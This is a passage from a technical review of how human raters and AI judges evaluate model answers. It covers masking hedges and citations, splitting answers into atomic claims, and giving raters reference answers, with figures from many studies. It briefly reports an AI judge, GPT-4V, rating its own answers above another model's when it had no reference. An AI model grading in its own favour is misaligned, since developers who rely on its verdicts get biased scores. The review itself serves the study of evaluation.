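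This suggests that the markers hardly mattered, but the raters had the correct answer in front of them and only needed to compare two texts, so they had little reason to go by tone. The crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues had to look up the facts themselves. The test is also small enough to miss a true difference of about five points, and accuracy alone would not show whether hedges made raters stricter.

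AI judges did react to hedges, even when they had the correct answer. When GPT-4o judged answers written by GPT-4, adding hedges lowered the share of right answers it approved from 92.7% to 73.7% and the share of wrong ones from 17.9% to 11.4%. By the formulas given earlier, c rises from −0.27 to 0.29 and d' falls from 2.37 to 1.84, so the hedges made this judge much stricter and somewhat worse at telling right from wrong. Hiding hedges may therefore help AI judges more than it helps people who have a reference answer.

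### Citation marks

Citation marks are easier for a program to find than hedges, and they can impress people who never open the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five, and the links were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Participants hovered over a citation to view it in only 9.8% of the answers that had any.

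The effect is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The analysis also treats ten ratings by the same person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Ding and colleagues' regression gives weak support for their conclusion that even random citations increase trust. Citations add 0.39 points and random ones take away 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 that could easily be due to chance.

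Votes on chatbots that search the web suggest that users reward citations without checking them. In *Search Arena* (2025), the number of irrelevant citations in an answer predicted users' votes almost as strongly as the number of supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

Experts seem to judge citations more carefully. The researchers who voted in *SciArena* (2025), a similar comparison of answers to scientific questions, preferred citations that matched the claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues analysed 12,249 of these votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) and found that answers with more citations were slightly less likely to win. In another 169 comparisons by PhD-level raters, answers did worse when their citations did not match their own reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered the chance of winning by 10.1 percentage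 points. The four AI judges tested on the same comparisons did not clearly penalise the mismatches.

These are correlations, but they suggest that the value of hiding citations depends on the rater. Hiding them would remove a distraction for a casual user, but it would deprive an expert with access to the sources of useful evidence.

### Why a hedge can be content

The main objection to masking is that an honest hedge is part of an answer's content. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. People can use calibrated confidence well. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, an assistant sounded certain when it was right and hedged when it was wrong. Over 50 rounds of questions that few participants could have answered alone, they correctly decided whether to rely on the assistant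 97% of the time.

Squared error, a common way to score calibration, is (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and lower is better. Suppose two answers assert the same false statement, one with 100% confidence and the other with 70%. Their squared errors are 1.00 and 0.49. If the confidence is hidden, the two answers look identical and raters give them the same verdict, so the second answer gets no credit for expressing doubt.

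Hiding confidence from raters discards information that matters over many answers. If a model is right on 70% of a set of questions and always states 100% confidence, its average squared error is 0.30. If it always states 70%, the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the lowest that any single figure can achieve. But raters who cannot see the confidence approve both versions equally often, so training on their ratings does not reward the model for stating 70%.

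Ordinary ratings may penalise honest doubt even more. In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. A reward model trained on this data gave plain openings an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Masking hedges would stop raters from penalising them, but it would not reward a model for using them well.

### Judging correctness first and calibration afterwards

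Developers could address this objection with a two-stage protocol. The interface first hides the confidence markers while the rater judges whether the answer is correct. It then locks the verdict, so that a confident tone cannot change it, and shows the markers. The developer scores how well the stated confidence fits the verdict.

The second stage requires converting each hedge into a confidence between 0 and 1. AI models may be able to do this, since their readings of hedges in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human readings. A simple combined score would give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, then subtract the squared difference between the confidence and that point value.

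| Answer | Score with markers hidden throughout | Two-stage score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100% confident | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right, 70% confident | 1 | 0.91 |
| Wrong, 70% confident | 0 | −0.49 |
| Wrong, 100% confident | 0 | −1.00 |

Under this rule, the model that is right 70% of the time scores higher on average if it states 70% confidence (0.49 points) than if it always claims certainty (0.40 points).

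However, the calibration score depends on the accuracy of the first-stage verdicts. Suppose raters approve 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, as with the ordinary interface in the earlier example. They would approve 77.5% of the answers from this model, which is right 70% of the time. The model would then score best by stating 77.5% confidence instead of 70%. Gold labels would solve this problem where they exist.

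Developers can hide citations in a similar way. The rater first judges how plausible the answer is without the citation marks, and the interface then restores them so the rater can check whether the sources support the claims. The first judgment should stay provisional, because an invented statistic can look plausible until someone looks for its source.

The protocol is simplest to apply when an answer contains a single claim. A longer answer may state a date confidently and a cause tentatively, and one verdict with one confidence figure cannot represent both levels of confidence.

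## Splitting answers into single claims

A rater who gives one verdict on a long answer can easily overlook a false detail among many accurate ones. Splitting the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, lets the rater judge that detail by itself. It also removes much of the presentation, because a list of short statements has no headings or bold type and few of the connecting phrases that make an answer read smoothly.

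*CREDENCE* (2026) explains how an AI verifier, a model that checks statements against evidence, can miss false details when it judges a compound statement as a whole. If the evidence strongly supports two parts of the statement and contradicts a third, the support can outweigh the contradiction, and the verifier accepts all three. A verifier that scores each part separately can catch the false one. Only a few experiments have tested whether human raters also benefit from scoring parts separately.

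### What counts as one claim

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) defines an atomic claim as a minimal fact that describes a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. A claim should be unambiguous, verifiable, understandable without the surrounding text, and impossible to divide further without losing meaning. The annotators split 500 answers to Chinese questions into 4,956 claims, about ten per answer. They did not split sentences that expressed opinions (258 of 2,907) or gave instructions (64).

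Researchers disagree about how finely to split answers, and people and programs sometimes split the same sentence differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of those 66. Very fine splitting can change a claim's meaning. For example, "The drug is safe for adults under 65" does not mean the same as the two claims "The drug is safe for adults" and "Some adults are under 65."

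### Two answers as lists of claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for pairwise comparison built around atomic claims. Raters first see two full answers side by side. When they click a button, the answers move to the edges of the screen and a list of claims from each appears between them.

To prepare the lists, a program cuts each answer into sentences, and GPT-4o splits every sentence into claims. The prompt encourages GPT-4o to keep the original wording, though it sometimes adds or changes a few words. Another model scores each claim's relevance to the user's question from 0 to 1. The interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey and keeps all claims in their original order unless the rater sorts them by relevance.

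To find similar claims in the two answers, the system then turns each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and draws a link between claims whose lists are close enough. GPT-4o gives each link a keyword. When a rater points at the keyword, the interface highlights both claims and the passages they came from.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films and is now developing his first feature. They split it into four claims: "He has acting roles", one that he has written two short films, one that he has directed two short films, and one about the feature. Each claim is easy to check, but the list no longer shows that he wrote and directed the *same* two films, so someone who reads only the claims could think there were four.

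The prompt itself contains a more serious loss of meaning. One of its example sentences begins "That's why the driver needs to be paying attention", and the corresponding claim is just "driver needs to be paying attention". "That's why" presents the statement as a conclusion from something earlier. Without those words, a rater has no reason to check whether the conclusion follows.

### What the raters gained

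Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers online. Each person chose the more helpful answer in ten pairs, five shown with DxHF and five in an ordinary side-by-side display. Their choices matched the gold label 61.6% of the time with the ordinary display and 66.3% with DxHF (p = 0.029). Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

Across 800 comparisons per interface, the gain is about 38 more matches, or one more in every 21 comparisons. Raters had to choose one of two answers, so the gain could not have come from stricter rating.

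The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, when the researchers excluded participants with the highest certainty rating, leaving 138. This fits the earlier suggestion that polish sways people most when they do not know the answer. But participants rated their certainty after judging each pair, so the interface may have influenced who counted as uncertain. The researchers also tested the gain within this group but did not test whether it differed from the gain among the most certain participants.

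The gold labels came from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic had chosen the more helpful of two answers. A match therefore means a participant agreed with an earlier rater, who may have been wrong about the facts. If the earlier rater had chosen the worse answer because it was more polished, a participant who chose the better one would have counted as inaccurate.

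The selection of answers also limits the result. Shi and colleagues removed answers of fewer than five sentences, pairs that differed by more than 30 words in length, and questions that required specialist knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether splitting answers reduces the influence of length on raters, which had the largest effect on votes in Chatbot Arena. Only ten pairs remained, so one or two that happened to suit the interface could account for much of the gain.

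In a follow-up study, 36 people each judged three pairs with the full interface, three without the links and three without the relevance shading. Accuracy was 66.7%, 65.7% and about 63%, or 72, 71 and 68 matches out of 108 comparisons per version, which is too close to rank the versions. People rated the full version as more useful (4.31 out of 5, against 3.94 and 3.81). All three versions showed split claims, so the study cannot show how much splitting contributed.

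Shi and colleagues also ran a test with simulated raters, in which GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of whole answers or of single claims. The simulated rater then chose answer A with probability

P(A) = σ(β(s_A − s_B))

where σ is the same function as in style control, s_A and s_B are the two scores, and a higher β means more consistent choices. Splitting appeared to help most when β was low, that is, when the rater was erratic. But the whole answer received one score between 0 and 1, whereas the printed formula for split answers adds up the scores of all the claims (the text calls the result an average). Suppose A and B score 0.8 and 0.6 as wholes. With β = 1, the simulated rater picks A 55% of the time. If each answer has ten claims with the same average scores, the totals are 8 and 6, and the rater picks A 88% of the time without any better information. If the researchers used the formula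 as printed, much of the simulated benefit could come from this change of scale. Adding up scores also favours the answer with more claims, which matters when developers train models against such ratings.

### Agreement between raters

Splitting has a clearer effect on how much raters agree with each other. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles were faithful to their sources. In one method, raters gave each summary an overall rating. In the other, each summary was divided into short units, usually clauses, and raters judged whether the source supported each unit. The score was the share of supported units. Three people judged every summary by each method.

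| Summaries | Spread between raters, overall rating | Spread between raters, clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores on a 100-point scale. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order, but scoring clause by clause measured the differences between the systems more precisely.

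Some of this improvement comes from averaging many yes-or-no judgments, which partly cancels out random errors even if each judgment is no more careful than an overall impression. Different raters may also explain some of the change for the stories, where the spread shrank most, because Krishna and colleagues took the overall ratings from an earlier project with its own raters. A smaller spread does not prove greater accuracy, since people who agree can share the same mistake.

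In a smaller experiment that did test accuracy, Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 summary units and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters classified 93% correctly when they had only the source text, and 92% when the interface also highlighted passages that might support the unit. People can evidently judge single clauses well against a source they have read, but no group judged whole summaries for comparison. Most raters who answered a questionnaire said they still needed to read the entire source.

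Judging every clause of a long text is slow, so Krishna and colleagues calculated what would happen if each rater judged a random half. The resulting scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%. Judging half the clauses works best for texts with many errors. If a summary contains a single false clause, a rater who sees half the clauses has a 50% chance of missing it. Three raters with independent random halves have a 12.5% chance of all missing it.

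### What people notice in fragments

Fragments can also change which faults people look for. In *EVALET*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten people with experience of language models to inspect AI-written horror stories and advertisements, together with an AI judge's evaluations of them. One version of their tool, Evalet, showed the judge's verdicts on individual passages, while the other showed an overall score and explanation for each text. Participants had 15 minutes with each version, on different tasks, to list problems in the texts and the evaluations.

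With fragments, they found more faults in the evaluations, an average of 3.4 against 2.3 (p = 0.04). They found fewer faults in the texts, 2.7 against 3.6, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). They also opened fewer full texts and told the researchers that they tended to lose sight of the "bigger picture", such as structure and coherence. One of the DxHF participants similarly worried that claim-by-claim analysis could mislead someone who did not read the entire text.

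Evalet is a tool for checking an AI judge, so its results apply only indirectly to people who rate answers. The results suggest that raters who work through fragments should also have to read the whole answer. DxHF keeps the full text on screen but does not ensure that raters read it.

In a separate test, the AI judge picked the answer that people preferred in 80.1% of pairs when it judged fragments, compared with 75.5% when it scored whole answers. But when a user asked how to stab a balloon to make it pop, the fragment method flagged several sentences of the answer as harmful, though they were harmless in the context of the question.

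### When more claims mean more mistakes

The verdicts on single claims have to be combined into a verdict on the whole answer. DxHF leaves this to the rater, and LongEval averages the verdicts. Fact-checking systems often reject a text if any claim in it fails. This prevents many true claims from outweighing a false one, but it also rejects a correct answer whenever the checker wrongly fails one of its claims.

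Suppose a rater approves 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones, makes errors independently across claims, and passes an answer only after approving every claim in it. An answer with ten true claims passes 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and an answer with nine true claims and one false one passes 19% of the time (0.30 × 0.95⁹). The rater's d' falls from 2.17 on single claims to 1.13 on whole answers, and c rises from −0.56 to 0.32, which means the rater is lenient on single claims but strict on whole answers.

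Experiments with AI verifiers show a similar trade-off. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared verifiers on whole texts and on texts that a language model had split. The table gives results for the splitting method of FActScore, a widely used system that scores a text by the share of its atomic claims that a source supports. Balanced accuracy averages a verifier's accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50%.

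| AI verifier and text | Balanced accuracy, whole | Balanced accuracy, split |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, short Wikipedia claims | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| MiniCheck, short Wikipedia claims | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| MiniCheck, the same claims with the preceding sentences | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | 57.9% |

Splitting slightly helped the weak verifier and hurt the strong ones, except when texts were so long that the strong verifier was close to guessing even without splitting. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects: simpler claims are easier to verify, but each additional claim gives the splitter or the evidence search another chance to fail. A strong verifier gains little from simpler claims but is exposed to all the new errors. *MiniCheck* (2024) had already found that splitting gave GPT-4 almost no benefit and cost two to four times as much.

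Whether splitting helps also depends on the evidence supplied with each claim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims, and human annotators picked out the sentences in news articles that bore on each claim. Splitting improved an AI verifier's verdicts on the rumours when each claim came with its own sentences. When the researchers repeated the same general evidence after every claim, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. A list of claims may therefore do little for a rater who has no matching evidence. A later section covers interfaces that make raters search for it.

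Akhter and colleagues also found that wrong verdicts on single claims harmed the final verdict more than abstentions did. If the same holds for people, an interface should let raters mark a claim as "cannot tell" instead of forcing them to guess.

In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered an AI verifier's accuracy, mainly because some of the questions led it to reason about side issues. DxHF tries to avoid this by ranking claims by their relevance to the question, but a less relevant claim can still be important to the verdict. For example, an invented figure in an aside might get a low score and appear in pale grey, making it easier to miss than in the original paragraph.

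### How the splitter's errors reach the rating

A rater who judges a list of claims is partly judging the program that split the answer into those claims. Hu and colleagues sorted the errors such programs make into omitted context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning. In one example, an answer about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter aircraft ended with a sentence naming the factors that the aircraft's success would depend on. One program dropped that sentence. Another produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which does not identify the aircraft or what the factor affects.

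Each type of error affects a score differently. If an answer makes nine true claims and one false one, its score should be 90%. If the splitter drops the false claim, the score rises to 100%. If it breaks the false claim into three false ones, the score falls to 9 out of 12, or 75%. If it adds a false claim that the answer never made, the score is 9 out of 11, or 82%. A developer who trains a model on these scores would reward or penalise it for the splitter's errors. The DxHF prompt also contains two nearly identical claims drawn from one statement, that a driver must have ideas about what to do.

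*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) confirms that a text's FActScore depends on the splitting method. It recommends deleting any claim that the original sentence does not support, which removed an average of 1.2 out of 43.5 claims for one method. This filter cannot restore claims that the split left out. Hu and colleagues instead had GPT-4o look for errors in the split ChatGPT answers and revise them, which raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its 65.3% on whole answers.

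Good splitters may no longer make many serious mistakes. In *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks answers to veterinary questions, researchers found mostly minor problems in 11 of the 120 split passages they inspected. Five slightly changed the meaning, and none left anything out. Correcting the problems changed the system's combined scores by an average of only 0.006 across all 120 passages. But these passages were factual, and a splitter that keeps every fact in an argument can still lose the reasoning that connects them.

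### True claims in a misleading answer

Splitting exposes errors within a claim, such as a wrong date or an invented statistic. It tends to hide errors in how claims connect, and it cannot show what the answer left out.

Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is a good choice for a headache. The answer states that ibuprofen relieves headaches, that shops sell it without a prescription, and that most healthy adults tolerate it well for a few days, then recommends it. All three facts are true, but the recommendation does not follow from them, because this user is not a typical healthy adult. The answer also omits the decisive fact that taking ibuprofen with warfarin increases the risk of serious bleeding.

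A rater who checks the three facts one by one would approve all of them and could give the answer full marks. Zhang and colleagues' procedure would leave the recommendation off the list because it is advice, not a fact. If a splitter did include it, the rater would see it without the reasons that fail to support it.

DxHF's pairwise design offers some protection here. If the other answer mentions the bleeding risk, that claim appears in its list with no link to the opposite side, and the rater may notice the gap, provided the relevance model does not fade the claim. If both answers omit the risk, nothing in the interface shows that it is missing.

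Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested AI judges on texts that mislead through order alone. They broke 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had GPT-4o-mini write a smooth story in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. Each event in the altered version did happen, but the outing now comes first, so it seems to have provoked the violence and the blame shifts to Amy. Human annotators checked a sample and confirmed that at least 96% of the altered stories at every level of difficulty had changed the meaning.

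The researchers measured how often a judge scored an accurate summary above a misleading one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore's claim-by-claim method, running on GPT-4o-mini, reached 50.5%, while the same model reached 64.2% when it read the whole text. Splitting the text into claims therefore left the judge doing little better than guessing, though reading the whole text was still far from reliable. People might do better, but a person who saw only the separate events would face the same problem as the claim-by-claim judge.

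Developers can restore some of the lost connections. Zheng and colleagues built a method that checks the order of events as well as each fact, and it outperformed existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a splitter to identify causes, comparisons and time order before writing claims, and to preserve them. It produced about 8 claims per text, compared with 23 for FActScore's method, and AI verification improved by 6.2 points on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. It beat another method that also produced about 8 claims by only 2 points, so most of the improvement may come from splitting the text into fewer claims.

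Keeping the connections between claims does not solve the problem of omission. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of the facts that AI models lose when they discuss news articles with one another, points out that the remaining facts can mislead if a caveat or counterevidence is lost. To look for such cases, the researchers gave an AI judge both the full list of facts from the article and those that survived the discussion. A rater who has only the claims in an answer has no full list to compare them with, and so would notice a missing warning about combining warfarin and ibuprofen only by already knowing that the combination is dangerous.

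## Giving raters a reference answer

A reference answer is a trusted answer shown next to the one under review. A rater who does not know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin could learn it from the reference. The reference also changes the rater's task from, in effect, judging whether an answer is convincing, which polish can sway, to checking whether it agrees with what is already known.

For example, an exam question in Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024), *LFQA-E*, asks for the types of white blood cell and their percentages. The reference answer gives 50–70% for neutrophils, 20–40% for lymphocytes, 3–8% for monocytes, 0.5–5% for eosinophils and at most 1% for basophils. Suppose one answer says in smooth, orderly prose that lymphocytes are the most common type, at 50–70%, followed by neutrophils at 20–40%. Another reads "neutrophil most, 60 percent or so, then lymphocyte 30, monocyte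 5, eosinophil few, basophil nearly none." A rater without medical training would probably prefer the first. With the reference on screen, the rater can see that the first answer swapped the figures for neutrophils and lymphocytes and that the second is right.

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) told AI judges to rate how truthful an answer was when they had no reference, and how consistent it was with the reference when they had one. These are different tasks, and they give the same result only if the reference is correct and covers every acceptable answer, and the judges compare meaning rather than wording.

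### Four references for the same translations

Research on machine translation offers the best evidence on whether raters compare an answer with a reference by meaning or by wording. Raters in these studies often see a human translation instead of the foreign original, so they need to know only one language. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) tested whether the scores depend on which human translation the raters see.

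Twenty native English speakers, all translators or researchers in related fields, judged the same 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences. Each sentence had four reference translations, written by different teams of professional translators. The raters were in four groups of five, and each group saw a different set of references. Raters scored how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

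One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you."

| Group | Reference for this sentence | Average score for this sentence | Average score for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 | 1.98 |
| 2 | However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 | 2.34 |
| 3 | However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 | 2.56 |
| 4 | But you can't choose that. | 2.8 | 2.74 |

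Group 1 was the strictest overall but gave this sentence its highest score, probably because the group's reference was almost identical to it. Still, 3.4 is low for a translation that keeps the whole meaning, so the clumsy English may have lowered the score even though raters were supposed to judge only meaning. Some of the lower scores may be fair, because "not everything is up to you" allows that some things are, while "all this is beyond your control" does not.

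Fomicheva and Specia's main conclusion was that references strongly bias raters, and they recommended comparing translations with the original text instead. They based this conclusion on agreement between raters, measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.197 for pairs of raters with the same reference and 0.163 for pairs with different ones. They had picked sentences for which a word-matching program gave very different scores depending on the reference, so their test was harder than ordinary evaluation.

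### Why a second study disagreed

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed the data and found that the first study's margins of error were far too narrow. With correct margins, the difference in kappa could easily be due to chance.

They also questioned the difference in average scores. The four groups' averages spanned 0.76 points, but individual raters within a single group, who all had the same references, differed by as much as 0.97. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because averages of five raters' scores should vary much less than individual raters' scores. A rough calculation from the ranges Ma and colleagues report suggests that chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest of four such averages by about 0.3 points. Something else probably contributed to the 0.76-point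 difference. It may have been the references, or the groups may have differed in other ways, since Fomicheva and Specia do not describe assigning raters at random.

Ma and colleagues then ran a new experiment in which professional translators corrected each machine translation without seeing any reference. Crowdworkers scored the machine translation against this corrected version and, in a separate run, against an ordinary reference. The corrected version differs from the machine translation only where the translator thought a change was needed, so a good translation should not lose points for its choice of words. If ordinary references lead raters to penalise unfamiliar wording, some translations should score well against the corrected version and badly against the reference.

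This hardly happened, as the two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for the 100 Chinese sentences and 0.854 for 70 translations from English into Spanish. BLEU, a program that counts matching sequences of words, correlated at only 0.399 and 0.588 with the scores against the corrected versions. People are evidently much better than a word-matching program at disregarding differences in wording.

The studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because a correlation measures whether two sets of scores rank translations similarly, not whether one set is lower throughout. A loosely worded reference could make raters stricter with every translation without changing which ones they consider best, and the group averages are weak evidence that it does make them stricter. This would matter little when raters compare two answers to the same question using the same reference. It would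 matter more when developers compare absolute scores across questions, because an answer could score lower if its reference made raters stricter.

### Checking long answers against key points

Translation raters compare one sentence with another. Raters of long answers need a procedure for using a reference, because an answer can agree with it on some points, contradict it on others and leave out the rest. Fan and colleagues built one for LFQA-E, a collection of 7,323 comparisons between answers to 1,618 questions from Chinese exams and the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The answers came from people and from language models.

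Annotators first extracted the key information needed to answer the question from the reference. They then looked for similar statements in both answers and chose the answer that covered more of the key information, or declared a tie. The ten annotators had relevant backgrounds, and each had to reach 90% consistency on 35 practice records before starting. Two people judged every comparison independently, at about seven minutes per comparison. Their kappa was about 0.65, much higher than in the translation study, but the tasks differ too much to credit the procedure with the whole difference.

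To measure human performance, Fan and colleagues had three more annotators, all with doctorates, repeat the task. Their accuracy and F1 scores ranged from 73.3 to 79.9 out of 100. Random guessing among the three options would be right about a third of the time. The labels came from other people using the same procedure, so these scores measure how consistently people apply the procedure, not how often they identify the better answer. Every annotator had a reference, so the study also cannot show how much the references helped.

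Matching key points can again give longer answers an advantage. A longer answer has more chances to mention something in the reference, and an annotator looking for matches may overlook a false statement on a subject the reference doesn't cover. Fan and colleagues may have added to this problem by having GPT-4o tidy up the human answers. A check of 100 answers found a new key point in only one. But in an example they print, a student's "Serious soil erosion" became a statement that erosion had severely depleted the land, which a generous annotator might count as an extra point.

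### What references do for AI judges

Studies of AI judges have directly compared grading with and without a reference answer. In *SciEx*, Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2024) collected 154 questions from university computer science exams and had lecturers, and then AI judges, grade the answers of seven language models. The table shows the correlation between the judges' grades and the lecturers' when the judges saw no examples of graded answers.

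| AI judge and type of question | Without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, text only | 0.232 | 0.311 |
| Llama 3, text only | 0.452 | 0.603 |
| GPT-4V, text only | 0.607 | 0.696 |
| GPT-4V, with images | 0.677 | 0.539 |

References helped all three judges on text questions, but not in every setting. When Mixtral was given one graded answer from a different exam, adding references lowered its correlation from 0.364 to 0.275. The drop on image questions may be due to chance, since there were only 33 such questions and the direction of the effect varied when the judges were also given graded examples.

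Without reference answers, GPT-4V always ranked its own answers above Claude's, whereas the lecturers ranked Claude's slightly higher. Dinh and colleagues conclude that references matter most when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. The lecturers also noticed that some model answers were well written but had poor content. Students who write well usually have good content too, so experienced graders may have learned to treat good writing as a sign of good content, which is less reliable for AI answers.

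Guerra and colleagues found a larger effect. Four small AI judges rated a correct and a wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave 73.3% of the correct answers a 4 or 5 without a reference, and 97.5% with one. The gap between the average ratings of correct and wrong answers grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points. However, the correct answers seem to have been the references themselves, so the judges only had to recognise identical text. The wrong answers are a fairer test, and their average rating fell from 2.32 to 1.60.

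No published experiment appears to have given some human raters a reference, withheld it from others and measured how many fluent wrong answers each group approved. The AI results suggest that a reference would help people who do not know the subject, but tests of AI judges cannot measure whether people keep reading the reference carefully after hours of work. In the small experiment on hedges described earlier, raters who had the correct answer were about equally accurate however confident an answer sounded, which is somewhat encouraging.

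### Right answers that differ from the reference

Even people who compare meaning can reject a correct answer if the reference gives a different one. In the Spanish experiment by Ma and colleagues, the reference translation of "A straightforward man" was "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). The machine translation was "Un hombre sencillo" (a plain or unpretentious man), which scored badly. Both translations are correct, but they mean different things.

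A reference answer is more likely to miss valid points when the question is open. In LFQA-E, one user asked how the police track down a fugitive. The reference mentions the suspect's contacts, local television, licence plate scanners and social media. One answer describes tracking dogs and the other describes roadblocks. Both methods are real, but neither counts as a key point because the reference doesn't include them.

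Developers could provide several references and let raters accept an answer that agrees with any of them. "Beyond the control of you" would then get its best score, 3.4, instead of the 2.55 it averages across the four groups. No group in that study saw all four references, so its results do not show how people would use them. A Google study that jlibovicky (2020) summarises in *Machine Translation Weekly 38* found that extra references did not help automatic scoring programs. People may benefit more, since they understand paraphrases, but they would also have more to read, and a wrong answer would be more likely to partly match one of the references.

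A list of required points with accepted alternatives is more compact. Chen and Wan (2024) describe one in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*. The physics question asked students to explain why swimmers reach the bottom of two frictionless water slides of equal height at the same speed. Human graders gave one point for naming either conservation of energy or the theorem that relates work to kinetic energy. They gave a second for mentioning that the slide is frictionless, that gravity does all the work, or that no outside force changes the mechanical energy. The third was for describing, in terms of energy or work, how the fall produces the swimmer's speed.

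With such a list, a grader can accept two different lines of reasoning that a single model solution might not allow. Chen and Wan gave their AI judge the list but no reference answer, partly because at least two earlier studies had found that reference answers can make AI grading of multi-step problems worse. The judge agreed with human graders in 70–80% of cases, at least as often as two human graders agreed with each other, so the list did not remove disagreement between people. It also works only if its author can foresee the acceptable alternatives, which is easier for introductory physics than for advice on a personal problem.

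### When the reference is wrong

An error in a reference affects every rater who relies on it. Ma and colleagues found one good translation from Chinese that got a below-average score because the reference contained a mistake. Each translation had at least 15 assessments, and averaging them could remove individual raters' slips but not the effect of an error in the reference they shared.

Suppose three raters each independently misjudge 20% of answers. A majority vote is then wrong 10.4% of the time. If all three instead follow references that lead to the wrong verdict in 5% of cases, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, the same as each rater alone. The references make the ratings more accurate, but adding raters no longer helps. Because the raters all make the same mistakes, developers also cannot find the bad references by looking for disagreement.

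Checking references beforehand catches some errors but not all. Two annotators reviewed each reference in LFQA-E, and Fan and colleagues discarded any that either annotator found invalid. According to one reference that passed, an explanation of swear words, the US Federal Communications Commission defines profanity as using such words in exclamations and obscenity as using them to describe acts. The commission actually applies a three-part legal test for obscenity, which concerns sexual material. An annotator who took the reference's definition as a key point would mark down an answer that described the real test.

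Developers could expose some of these errors by asking raters to answer the question, or judge the answer, before they see the reference. If several raters independently reach the same answer and the reference contradicts it, the developer has a reason to check the reference. Guerra and colleagues suggest a similar order for AI judges, which would rate an answer alone before seeing what other AI systems wrote about the question.

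Raters who answer before seeing a reference may still be swayed by it. In the same study, language models answered a question and then read six statements of the same wrong answer, attributed to different people. When they answered again, a classifier's average estimated probability that they supported the wrong answer was 32.6% on one set of questions, compared with 14.2% when they answered again without seeing any statements. People may also defer to a reference that looks authoritative, so the interface should save their first answer. However, a rater who does not know the subject may not have a useful first answer.

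No one has tested how often people follow a wrong reference against their own better judgment. Researchers could do so with a dataset like the one released with *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), which pairs model answers to finance questions with human labels of whether each answer is correct. They would give one group of raters a correct reference and another group the same reference with an error planted in it.

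### Questions without a reference

Developers most need reliable ratings for questions that their raters cannot answer, and these questions often have no reference answer. Even in SciEx, where lecturers had written the exams, 34 of the 154 questions had none. Fan and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model to write answers for LFQA-E because annotators would have struggled to tell stronger models' answers apart. Their results therefore provide little evidence about using references to judge models that know more than the raters.

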